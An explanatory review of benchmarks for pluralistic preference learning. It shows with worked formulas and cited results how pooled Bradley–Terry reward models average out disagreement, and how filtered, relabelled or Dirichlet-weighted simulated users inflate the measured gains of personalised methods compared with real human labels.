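# Synthetic and real disagreement in benchmarks for pluralistic preference learning

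## How preference learning represents people who disagree

Pluralistic preference learning is the training of AI systems, mostly language models, on the judgements of people who want different things. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a chatbot to human preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to score highly under that model. Ordinary RLHF represents only one set of preferences. Researchers have proposed many ways to represent more than one, and they need data in which users disagree to compare these methods.

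Some of that data comes from people, but much of it comes from simulated users, which are rules, formulas or language models that produce preference labels in place of a person. The disagreement in simulated data is synthetic because the benchmark's designers built it in. Real disagreement means differences between the labels that identified people gave, whatever the cause. A method can perform very well on synthetic disagreement and still have little usable disagreement to learn from when the users are people. The formula that nearly all these methods share shows part of the reason.

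### One score for everyone

Preference learning starts from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the one that a person, or a simulated person, preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with language models. A participant asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. Few people would choose otherwise. In other pairs, both answers are correct, but one is long and thorough and the other is short, and which one is preferred depends on the reader.

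A reward model turns such labels into scores, with higher scores for preferred answers. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as the model allows. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it, and the labels don't determine a zero point. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the labels don't determine a common scale for different people either, and the learned rewards can be much larger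 for one user than for another.

A pooled model is one reward model, or one chatbot, trained on everyone's labels with no information about who gave them. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average log-probability of the labels is then

0.6 log σ(d) + 0.4 log σ(−d)

and its slope is 0.6 − σ(d). The slope reaches zero where σ(d) = 0.6, so the model settles on d = σ⁻¹(0.6) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove the general version: on the pairs in its training data, an unrestricted pooled model predicts exactly the share of votes that each answer received.

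No user in this population has a gap of 0.41. The function σ reaches 1 only at infinity, so a user who always prefers A has an infinite gap, and a user who always prefers B has an infinite gap in the other direction. Li and colleagues infer from this that the best answer for a user who always prefers the shorter answer is an empty one. The pooled prediction is also less accurate for the minority than for the majority, with errors of 60 and 40 percentage points. With a 90/10 split, the errors would be 90 and 10 points.

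When the chatbot trains on the scores, a modest lead for A becomes a near-total one. RLHF normally penalises a chatbot for straying from its starting behaviour. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their scores and β sets the penalty's strength. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, so a chatbot that began by giving A and B equally often would end up giving everyone A 98% of the time.

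Quite different populations can produce the same value of 0.41, which is a problem for anyone studying disagreement. Everyone might mildly prefer A and choose it six times in ten, or most people might have no preference and pick at random because they have to choose something on the form.

| Population | Learned gap | Best accuracy of a pooled model | Best accuracy of a personalised model | Chance that a person repeats the same choice |
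|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 0.41 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 0.41 | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% pick at random | 0.41 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A personalised model is a reward model or chatbot whose output also depends on which user it is serving. Its best possible accuracy is the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any model can reach in predicting people's labels, given how inconsistent those people are. The last column shows their self-consistency, which is how often a person gives the same judgement when asked again. The personalisation gain is the accuracy of a personalised model minus that of a pooled model trained on the same data. It can reach 40 points in the split population and is zero in the other two, whatever the method. Value disagreement is the part of disagreement that comes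 from stable differences in what people want or think right. It accounts for all of the disagreement in the split population and none of it in the population where everyone mildly prefers A.

More data of the same sort does not help. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that without information about the annotators, no M-estimator (roughly, no method that works by minimising an average loss over the data) can consistently estimate how much rewards vary across users. Ties add a further ambiguity. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a split vote may reflect lasting differences between people, ties that the forced choice has hidden, or both. Telling the populations apart requires at least two judgements from the same person, and therefore annotator-level data, which keeps each person's labels together with an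 identifier for that person.

When there are more than two possible answers, pooling amounts to an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the label but is not given to the model. They prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats a rival. The Borda count doesn't reflect how much the choice matters to each voter. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot for college applicants has mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits many users slightly but deprives a few of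 the information they most needed.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the pooled votes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry training recovers the pooled preference probabilities whenever some set of scores can generate them, and otherwise finds the nearest probabilities that scores can generate. For example, suppose three equal groups of users rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, even though each user's preferences are consistent.

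### Scores that depend on the user

The obvious repair is to put the user into the formula. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write the score as r(x, y, u), for prompt x, answer y and user u, in place of r(x, y). The rest of Bradley–Terry carries over:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

Modeling each person's preferences is hard because labels are scarce. One person may supply only a few dozen, whereas a pooled model can train on everyone's. Methods therefore differ mainly in what they share between users and what they keep separate.

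They are also tested on two kinds of user. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between accuracy on new pairs for seen users, whose labels were in the training data, and accuracy for unseen users, who arrive later and provide only a few labels. Seen users provide few labels too. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the methods below on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, and allowed 25 labelled pairs for each seen user and 12 for each unseen one.

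The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each user on that person's labels alone. Dong and colleagues note that with enough labels this would in theory give optimal personalisation, since other people's preferences don't interfere. But the model also can't learn from other users' labels, so a new user who has provided twelve labels gets a model trained on only those twelve.

Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues, uses one reward model for everyone but gives it an extra input. An encoder network reads a few of a user's labelled pairs and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, that represents the user's tastes. The score is then r(x, y, z). Training favours values of z that explain the user's labels and penalises distributions that stray from a fixed prior. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement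 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports "posterior collapse", in which z stops carrying information about the user, leaving what is in effect a pooled model. This failure is easy to miss, but one check is to reverse all of a user's labels, which creates an imaginary person with opposite tastes. If the encoder is working, the centre of the distribution moves to its mirror image and the spread stays the same.

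PAL borrows a geometric idea from psychology. Every user has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. Chen and colleagues build each ideal point aᵤ as a weighted average of K shared prototypes, with weights that are never negative and sum to one:

P(u prefers A to B) = h(‖f(B) − f(aᵤ)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(aᵤ)‖²)

The function f is a learned map into a space where distances match human judgements, and h is any suitable increasing function. PAL's "reward" is a distance, so lower is better. For an unseen user, PAL keeps the map and prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and compares directions instead of distances.

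Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) drops the geometry and mixes scores directly. In Bose, Xiong and colleagues' *LoRe* (2025), a shared network produces several basic rewards for each answer, and a user is a list of weights on them:

r(x, y, u) = wᵤ₁R₁(x, y) + wᵤ₂R₂(x, y) + … + wᵤ_B R_B(x, y)

Training fits the basic rewards and the seen users' weights together, after which a new user needs only new weights. Bose and colleagues observe that the prompt-dependent version of PAL is a special case of this formula, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Both assume that people's tastes vary along a small number of shared directions. A simulated user whose labels come from a weighted sum of reward models satisfies that assumption exactly, but whether real people do is an empirical question.

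Meta reward modelling (MRM) uses the same kind of weighted sum of basic rewards, but learns where a new user's weights should start. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) start each training user at shared weights w₀, take a few gradient steps on a small set of that user's labels, and measure the error on that user's other labels. They then adjust w₀ and the basic rewards to reduce the error after those steps. Their objective counts users more heavily when the model predicts their labels badly, because a plain average over users would favour the majority.

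Group preference optimisation (GPO) adapts to a new group without further training. The method, introduced in *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), attaches a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to an existing language model. The transformer reads a few answers with one group's scores for them, then predicts that group's scores for other answers. It is trained this way on many groups, with the split between examples and targets redrawn each time, so it can predict a new group's scores from examples alone. In the paper, a "group" can be a nation, an age bracket or a single person.

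The last method personalises the chatbot itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and takes an answer's score from the chatbot's own probabilities, as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the chatbot in training and π₀ the version it started from. In the personalised DPO of Li and colleagues, a learned user embedding, a block of numbers that the model processes as if it were text, precedes the prompt. One form of it is eᵤ = e₀ + oᵤ, a common part plus a personal offset, and the loss is a weighted mix of two terms:

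α × (DPO loss using eᵤ) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss using e₀)

The second term trains e₀ to serve "unseen" users, meaning those who have provided no labels at all. These users get roughly what an ordinary pooled chatbot would produce. This is a harder test than in LoRe or MRM, where new users provide about a dozen labels.

### Individuals, groups and shares of opinion

These methods do not all aim at the same target. Serving an individual means predicting what one particular person will choose. Serving a group means fitting answers to, say, Brazilians or people over 65, with the same treatment for every member. A third aim is to predict a distribution of opinion, where success means getting the proportions right. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as

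P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

which requires the model M to give each answer y to question x about as often as the humans H in population g do.

In the 60/40 population, the pooled model's prediction of 60% matches the distribution of opinion exactly but is wrong about every individual in the minority. Suppose a demographic label divides the population into two equal halves, and 80% of the first half prefer A but only 40% of the second do. A model given only the label can predict A for the first half and B for the second and be right 70% of the time, while a model given information about each individual can be right every time.

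A model can also predict the distribution for a whole population well and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points on each group. They treat personalisation for individuals as a related problem that needs its own evidence, because predicting individuals well does not show that a system covers the range of views in a population, and matching a population's shares does not show that any particular user got a suitable answer.

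In its main experiments, GPO predicted what proportion of a country or demographic group chose each survey option. VPL, PAL, LoRe and MRM predict which of two answers an individual user will choose.

### Real and simulated users, real and generated answers

Preference-learning datasets differ in where their users and answers come from. Xu and colleagues describe these two sources separately for their benchmarks. Each source can be real or synthetic, which gives four combinations. An answer counts as real here if people received or rated it for some purpose other than studying disagreement, even if a language model wrote it.

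| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | Chatbot Arena | HelpSteer2 with simulated users |
| Answers generated for the test | Community Alignment | PersonalLLM |

The source of the answers matters because people can disagree only about the options they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, cites decades of research on survey design showing that pre-selecting the options can strongly affect conclusions about what a population wants. A deep difference in taste will not show when two answers are nearly identical. Writing the answers to sit at opposite ends of one scale will bring out differences on that scale, including some that seldom arise in ordinary use.

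Whether users are real or synthetic matters because people sometimes change their answers, while a fixed scoring formula gives the same label every time. Dong and colleagues observe that synthetic datasets are therefore perfectly consistent by construction. Unless the designers add noise, synthetic users resemble the population split 60/40, one of the three with the same 0.41. The noise ceiling is 100%, and a personalised model could learn every disagreement.

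## Disagreement made by splitting or relabelling existing data

The easiest way to obtain users who disagree is to take an existing dataset and either divide it into "groups" or relabel it by rule. Poddar and colleagues did this because few public datasets contained labels made with conflicting aims, and they call the lack of realistic preference data from diverse users a key limitation of their work. The designers of such a benchmark decide whether the groups ever judge the same kind of pair and how often they disagree when they do, and how much a personalised model can gain depends on both choices.

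### Groups that label different prompts

The simplest method is to split the preference pairs by topic, source dataset, or the instructions the annotators followed, and treat each part as a group. This keeps the original labels and doesn't require discarding any pairs.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is already split by the instruction given to annotators. They chose the more helpful and honest answer in one part, and the answer that did not go along with a harmful request in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a single reward model on both parts without including the instruction in its input, which makes the instruction a hidden context.

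A split of this kind can contain two opposed groups and still leave a personalised model nothing to gain. Suppose group A labels only cooking prompts and always prefers the shorter answer, while group B labels only coding prompts and always prefers the longer one. The two groups would disagree about every pair if they saw the same ones, but they never do. A pooled model reads the prompt, so it can learn

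r(x, y) = r_A(x, y) if x is about cooking, and r_B(x, y) if x is about coding

and fit every label perfectly. Knowing who the user is adds nothing, because the prompt already reveals the group. The same labels could have come from a population in which everyone likes short recipes and long explanations of code.

HH-RLHF comes close to this case, since a harmful request in the prompt strongly suggests which instruction the annotator had. This clue does not work for some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to do what it should refuse. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so the two instructions favour different answers to the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. When they penalised answers with a wide range, the reward model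 preferred jailbroken answers much less often. This is useful for safety, but the conflict is between two sets of instructions, which the same annotator could have followed at different times.

In the other benchmarks in this section, the groups judge the same pairs, or pairs from a common pool of prompts, so the prompt does not reveal the group.

### Groups that label the same pairs

Poddar and colleagues built a toy dataset called Pets to test VPL, their method for inferring a user's tastes from a few labels. They had GPT-4 write 100 sentences about each of four animals. Each pair consists of two sentences about different animals, and the prompt is always the same request to talk about one kind of pet. Two groups of simulated users both rank birds first and rabbits last, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. Each user prefers the sentence about the animal they rank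 higher.

The four animals form six possible pairs, and the groups disagree about only one, dogs against cats. The full version of Pets keeps all six pairs, while the "divergent" version keeps only that one. In both versions, VPL learns about a user from one to four labelled pairs, all comparing dogs with cats, so a single label is enough to identify the user's group.

UltraFeedback-P applies the same idea to more realistic text. Its source, UltraFeedback, has 64,000 pairs of answers, with each answer scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user judges answers by one of these four qualities and prefers whichever answer scores higher on it.

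The two-user version, UF-P-2, has a helpfulness user and an honesty user. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two agreed or had no clear preference, which left about 4,000 pairs, or 6% of the original. The four-user version, UF-P-4, has one user for each score and a milder filter. It removes a pair entirely only if all four users agree about it, and also removes from each user's data the pairs that user scores as ties. That left about 7,500 pairs per user.

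Poddar and colleagues say they filtered the data so that no model could fit it without representing divergent preferences, and so that the few labels VPL reads would be informative about the user. Both aims are sensible for testing whether a method can tell users apart, but the filter also changes the size of the measured benefit.

Suppose two equal groups label the same 1,000 pairs and differ on 200 of them. A pooled model must be wrong for one group on each disputed pair, so it makes at least 200 errors on 2,000 labels, and its best possible accuracy is 90%. Deleting the 800 agreed pairs leaves the same 200 errors but only 400 labels, which lowers the best possible accuracy to 50%. A personalised model could reach 100% in both cases, so the largest possible gain from personalisation rises from 10 to 50 percentage points, even though no user's preferences have changed.

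The general formula is

largest possible gain = δ × (1 − q)

where δ is the share of pairs that the groups dispute, and q is the best accuracy on those pairs without knowing the user. For two equal groups that label the same pairs, q is 0.5. If one group supplies 70% of the labels, q is 0.7, because the model can side with the majority. In the cooking and coding example q is 1, so the gain is zero. Deleting the agreed pairs sets δ to 1.

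The calculation fits UF-P-2 exactly. Only two answers are possible and the users disagree about every remaining pair, so the honesty user's labels are the reverse of the helpfulness user's, and the honesty user always picks the less helpful answer. The best possible pooled accuracy is 50%, and the benchmark tests whether a model can tell two users with opposite preferences apart. UF-P-4 is less extreme. When all four users have a preference about a remaining pair, they split three to one or two to two, so a pooled model can be right at most 75% or 50% of the time, respectively.

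These are Poddar and colleagues' results with GPT-2, a small language model:

| Dataset | Pairs in dispute | Pooled model | VPL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairings | One pairing in six | 94.9% | 100% | 5.1 |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | All | 63.3% | 100% | 36.7 |
| UF-P-2 | All | 49.8% | 74.8% | 24.9 |
| UF-P-4 | All but unanimous pairs removed | 53.5% | 61.5% | 8.0 |

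The two Pets rows have the same users with the same tastes, but the gain is seven times larger in one than in the other. Poddar and colleagues explain that the pooled model beats 50% on dogs against cats because the groups are unequal in size. If the larger group supplied 70% of the labels, the best pooled accuracy on all pairings under the formula would be 95%, almost exactly what the pooled model scored.

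UF-P-2 works as intended as a test of whether a model can tell users apart. In a separate check, Poddar and colleagues trained on the honesty user alone, so that there was no disagreement. The ordinary reward model was right 77.0% of the time and VPL 77.2%. VPL's 75% on UF-P-2 is therefore close to the accuracy of a reward model for one known user. But the 25-point gain is an average over the 6% of pairs that the filter kept, so it is weak evidence of how often a user of the full dataset would notice the difference.

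### Putting the agreed pairs back

In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the two-user test that includes pairs on which the two users agree. They took their pairs from UF-P-4, where the helpfulness and honesty users often agree because the filter removed only unanimous pairs. To imitate a service with many users who each give little feedback, they also simulated 10,000 users with eight labels each, drawn from a survey of 25,993 pairs.

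Choi and colleagues' pooled model was right on 74.5% of the agreed pairs, 49.9% of the disputed ones and 61.8% overall, which implies that the groups disputed about half of the pairs. Getting every disputed pair right would therefore have raised overall accuracy by about 26 points. Their method, which infers a user's tastes from other users with similar labels, scored 63.8%, a gain of 2 points. Even separate reward models for the two groups, trained with the true group memberships and all the survey labels, reached only 64.5%. Choi and colleagues suggest that their language models were too small to pick up subtle differences between answers. With a larger language model, the separate reward models scored 4.8 points higher than the pooled one.

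VPL scored 61.1% overall, slightly below the pooled model. It scored only 50.3% on the disputed pairs, no better than guessing, compared with 75% in the original UF-P-2 test, where all the pairs were disputed. Restoring the agreed pairs to the test therefore cannot explain the result by itself.

The labels given to VPL may account for much of the drop. In the original test with GPT-2, every user's eight labels came from the same pool of 100 pairs, and each label distinguished the two users. Poddar and colleagues compare this to having new users answer questions from a fixed survey. In Choi and colleagues' version, the labels come from a pool about 260 times larger, and roughly half are on pairs the groups agree on, which carry no information about the user's group. Choi and colleagues also used a different language model, and they ran VPL as a competitor to their own method, so the set-up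 may not have suited it. Still, the original 25-point gain seems to have depended on users being easy to identify as well as on the choice of test pairs.

### Rules that leave room for compromise

The filter in UF-P-2 also leaves only pairs in which neither answer can please both users. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses two rules that a single text can satisfy. Its prompts come from IMDb film reviews. The majority group, which supplies 80% of the preference data, prefers whichever text a sentiment classifier rates as more positive. The minority group supplies the other 20% and prefers the shorter text. The researchers generated separate pairs for each group and describe no filtering for disagreement. They chose this design to control group sizes and to score the results against known preferences.

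If length had nothing to do with sentiment, the groups would disagree on half of all pairs. A pooled model could predict the majority's preference on those pairs, so the formula gives a maximum gain of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 points. The whole loss would fall on the minority, for whom the model would be right only half the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted one chatbot acceptable to both groups, rather than a personalised one for each, so they trained it to raise the score of whichever group was currently worse off. GPT-2 trained on a pooled reward wrote positive but wordy text, while the new objective led it to write text that was both positive and short. This works because the two preferences are compatible. If the minority had preferred negative reviews, no text could have satisfied both groups, and the same method would have produced something in between.

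Chen and colleagues used a different rule to test PAL, their method that represents each user as a mixture of shared prototypes. For each of many personas, Anthropic's persona dataset lists 500 statements that such a person would agree with and 500 that they would not. Chen and colleagues picked two to six personas, such as an interest in art, literature or maths, and created 10,000 simulated users for each. A user answers yes to a statement if it is on the "agree" list for their persona, and no otherwise. The two possible answers serve as the preference pair, and the method does not delete any data.

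Under this rule, a user who likes art says no to every statement about liking maths, although real people can like both. Adding groups also reduces disagreement about each statement, which makes the pooled model look better. With two groups, half of the users say yes to a statement that expresses one of the chosen interests and half say no, so a pooled model can be right 50% of the time. With six groups, five of the groups say no, and a model that always predicts "no" is right 83% of the time.

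PAL's accuracy rose to 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were personas and enough labels per user. Each simulated user has exactly one persona, so a model with the right number of prototypes can represent every user perfectly. The result confirms that PAL can recover this structure when the data contains it.

### New preferences for real people

Some benchmarks take data labelled by identified people and assign those people new preferences. Chen and colleagues did this with Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' choices between AI-generated images. More than one user had labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of these. They never disagreed on the validation and test pairs that more than one user had labelled. If two people labelled each of the 12,487 training pairs, a single model for all users could match 97.2% of the labels, leaving less than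 3 percentage points for personalisation to gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the low disagreement to the strict rubrics given to the labellers, and they decided to inject disagreement.

To build Pick-a-Filter, Chen and colleagues removed ties and kept the 234 people who had given more than 50 labels and appeared in both the training and test data. They sorted these people by how many labels they had given and divided them into two groups of 117. They assigned one group a preference for blue images and the other a preference for red. They then tinted one image in a chosen share of each person's pairs. Half the time they gave the winning image the group's preferred colour, and half the time they gave the losing image the other colour, so that a model could not learn that the tinted image always wins. They left the remaining pairs unchanged.

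Unusually, Pick-a-Filter keeps the labels people really gave and changes the images. On a tinted pair, the colour and the person's group fully determine the answer. At the highest share of tinted pairs, PAL was 95.2% accurate and a pooled model 75.4%. Chen and colleagues checked that PAL still did better than an off-the-shelf image model on untinted pairs, so it had not learned colour alone. But none of the 234 people had expressed a preference for blue or red, so the 20-point gain measures how well PAL detects a signal that the researchers added.

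The conference version of the PAL paper contains a less obvious case of relabelling. Its abstract reports that PAL is 36% more accurate for unseen users than the previous best method on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which hired workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues used Li and colleagues' variant of the dataset, which replaces the workers' choices with a rule about length. It keeps the ten workers who made the most comparisons and divides them into a majority who always prefer the longer summary and a minority who always prefer the shorter one. For unseen users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70% to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons to match.

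The two groups therefore disagree about every pair of summaries that differ in length. UF-P-2 has the same complete disagreement, but only because the pairs on which its groups agreed were deleted. PAL scored 92.8% for seen users and 91.6% for unseen ones, while ordinary DPO scored 58.9% and 55.4%. The 36-point lead for unseen users is also not a like-for-like comparison, because PAL had ten labels from each new user, whereas Li and colleagues' personalised DPO treats all new users alike.

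In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the choices that the ten most active workers had actually made. With one prototype, which makes PAL a pooled model, accuracy for seen users was 59.3%. It was 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.5% with ten. On the length labels, going from one prototype to two had raised accuracy from 60.0% to 92.8%. The preprint used a different and much smaller version of PAL, which may explain part of the difference.

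## Disagreement made by sampling the weights of simulated users

Splitting and relabelling produce a few groups, and all the users within each group have the same preferences. A more flexible method gives each simulated user a set of weights, one for each of several scoring models, and the user prefers the answer with the higher weighted score. A program can draw the weights at random, so the designer can create any number of users, each with different weights. The designer still chooses how much the weights vary between users, which largely determines how much personalisation can help.

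### Ten reward models and any number of users

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, created a benchmark of this kind that several later papers reuse. They gathered 37,919 open-ended prompts from existing datasets, dropped the longest and drew 10,402 at random, keeping 1,000 of them for testing. Eight leading language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered every prompt. Ten publicly available reward models then scored every answer. The score that simulated user u gives to answer y is

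R_u(x, y) = w_u1 RM_1(x, y) + w_u2 RM_2(x, y) + … + w_u10 RM_10(x, y)

where the weights are never negative and sum to one. To make a preference pair, Zollo and colleagues take the answers that the user scores highest and lowest out of the eight.

They wanted all eight answers to be good because they expected tastes to differ among answers of similar quality, whereas people mostly agree when one answer is plainly better. One record in their documentation shows a risk of this approach. The prompt asks for five words that rhyme with "cat", and the eight answers are nearly the same list of bat, hat, mat and so on. Most people would have no preference, but every simulated user has a favourite and a least favourite.

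The weights determine how a simulated user combines the ten reward models, but all the disagreement comes from the reward models themselves, and some of it may have little to do with taste. For example, two of the ten are the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of a Gemma reward model from one developer, and it is hard to say what difference in preferences would lead a person to agree with the smaller one over the larger.

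The models' scores may also be on different scales, and Zollo and colleagues don't describe any rescaling. If one model's scores for two answers typically differ by 5 and another's by 0.5, a user who weights these models 0.2 and 0.8 gets weighted differences of 1.0 and 0.4. That user usually prefers the answer that the first model scores higher, even though that model has the smaller weight.

### One number sets the amount of disagreement

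Zollo and colleagues draw the weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its one parameter is the concentration α. A small α puts almost all of a user's weight on a single reward model, while a large α spreads it almost evenly across all of them.

The sum of a user's squared weights measures this. It is 1 if one model has all the weight and 0.1 if ten models share it equally. With K models, the average value of each squared weight is (1 + α) / (K(1 + Kα)), and adding up all K of them gives

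expected sum of squared weights = (1 + α) / (1 + Kα)

The effect of α on disagreement also has an exact formula. For a pair of answers A and B, let d_k be reward model k's score for A minus its score for B. The gap between a user's scores for A and B is the average of the ten values of d_k, weighted by that user's weights. The mean of the users' gaps is the plain average of the d_k, whatever α is. Their standard deviation is s / √(1 + 10α), where s is the standard deviation of d_k across the ten models, so a larger α brings users' gaps closer together.

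As an example, suppose six reward models score A higher by one point and the other four score B higher by one point:

| α | Expected sum of squared weights | Users who prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 98% |

The population in the top row of the table is split 60/40, so personalisation could gain 40 points on this pair. In the bottom row it could gain 2, with the same reward models and the same two answers. Changing α cannot create disagreement if all ten reward models prefer A, because no weight is negative and every user will therefore prefer A too.

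Zollo and colleagues examined populations with α at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used 0.05 in their experiments. All three values are in the divided part of the table. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, their method of mixing a few shared rewards, with α at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, calling these settings "very diverse", "moderately diverse" and "near uniform". The last label is misleading, because the expected sum of squared weights at 0.1 is 0.55. That fits a user who puts 0.7 on one reward model and 0.25 on a second, which is far from equal weights.

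Even "very diverse" users agree about most things. Bose and colleagues' pooled model predicted about 86% of the labels at α = 0.001, so personalisation could add at most 14 percentage points. One likely reason is that each pair contains a user's best and worst answers, which probably differ in general quality as well as in appeal to that user.

Researchers are also free to choose how many users to simulate. Bose and colleagues simulated 2,000, Xu and colleagues 200, and *PAFO* (2026) 100 with 20 samples each. Two papers can therefore both report accuracy "on PersonalLLM" for quite different populations.

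### How the simulated users compare with people

To show that their simulated users disagree, Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 of them vote for the best of the eight answers to each test prompt. One answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. On roughly 60% of prompts, at least five answers received at least one vote.

For comparison, PersonalLLM also used a single reward model to score the answers on behalf of 1,000 described personas. A majority of personas preferred the same answer on close to 90% of prompts, and five or more answers were each preferred by at least one persona on only about 30%. That reward model is one of the ten used in PersonalLLM, so the comparison is partly between ten reward models and one.

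Counting favourites also can't distinguish taste from arbitrary choice. Ten scorers that each picked one of eight answers at random would name 5.9 different favourites on average, and so would look very diverse. A second check is more reassuring, because the simulated users' votes were more spread out on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where", as people's votes presumably would be.

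The only comparison with human data uses OpinionQA, a set of survey questions on subjects from science to romance, with answers from a large and varied sample of Americans. Zollo and colleagues had their simulated users choose among the survey's answers, then compared the share choosing each answer with the human share. The score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement along the answer scale needed to turn one set of shares into the other. The simulated population scored 0.839 against the US public, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. It also scored higher than the language models for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

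This score is not very impressive, because random answers can score almost as high. Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over a four-point scale, and moving everyone from one end to the other counts as a distance of 1. A population that answered at random would split 25/25/25/25 and score 0.83. OpenAI's ada, a small early model, came close to the simulated users throughout, scoring 0.833 against their 0.838 for people earning under $30,000. It scored higher than they did on the remaining group, people who had not finished high school.

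The comparison also covers only shares of opinion, not individuals. It doesn't check whether someone who gives a particular survey answer chooses the same chatbot answers as a matching simulated user would. The same simulated population represents every group, so it can't reproduce the differences between groups.

### Other users built from weights

Xu and colleagues replaced the reward models with human ratings from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated user has weights over these five attributes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. With five weights, an α of 0.1 gives an expected sum of squared weights of 0.73, compared with 0.55 in PersonalLLM, so the same α produces more single-minded users here.

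The ratings make the users easier to interpret but limit what they can disagree about. All users share the same ratings of how correct or verbose an answer is, and differ only in how much weight they give each rating. Since the weights are never negative, no user can prefer the less verbose of two answers with otherwise equal ratings. A simulated user can favor short answers only as a side effect of caring about something else, even though a wish for short answers is one of the most obvious differences between real users.

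*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) lets simulated users dislike features as well as like them. It computes 13 features of each answer in UltraFeedback, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user gives every feature a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike), so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The probability p of liking any given feature plays the same role as α in PersonalLLM. Two users agree about a feature with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 58% at the default of 0.7.

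These users have unusual tastes, based on features such as the number of adverbs in a response. Barreto and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's labels and asked them to predict others, and both did about as well as guessing. For a user who followed UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores, Gemini was right 62% of the time and GPT-4o 64%, but the ten labels made little difference there either, since Gemini scored 63% without them. Barreto and colleagues suggest that both models ignored the examples and relied on their own idea of a good answer, which has little to do with features like adverb counts.

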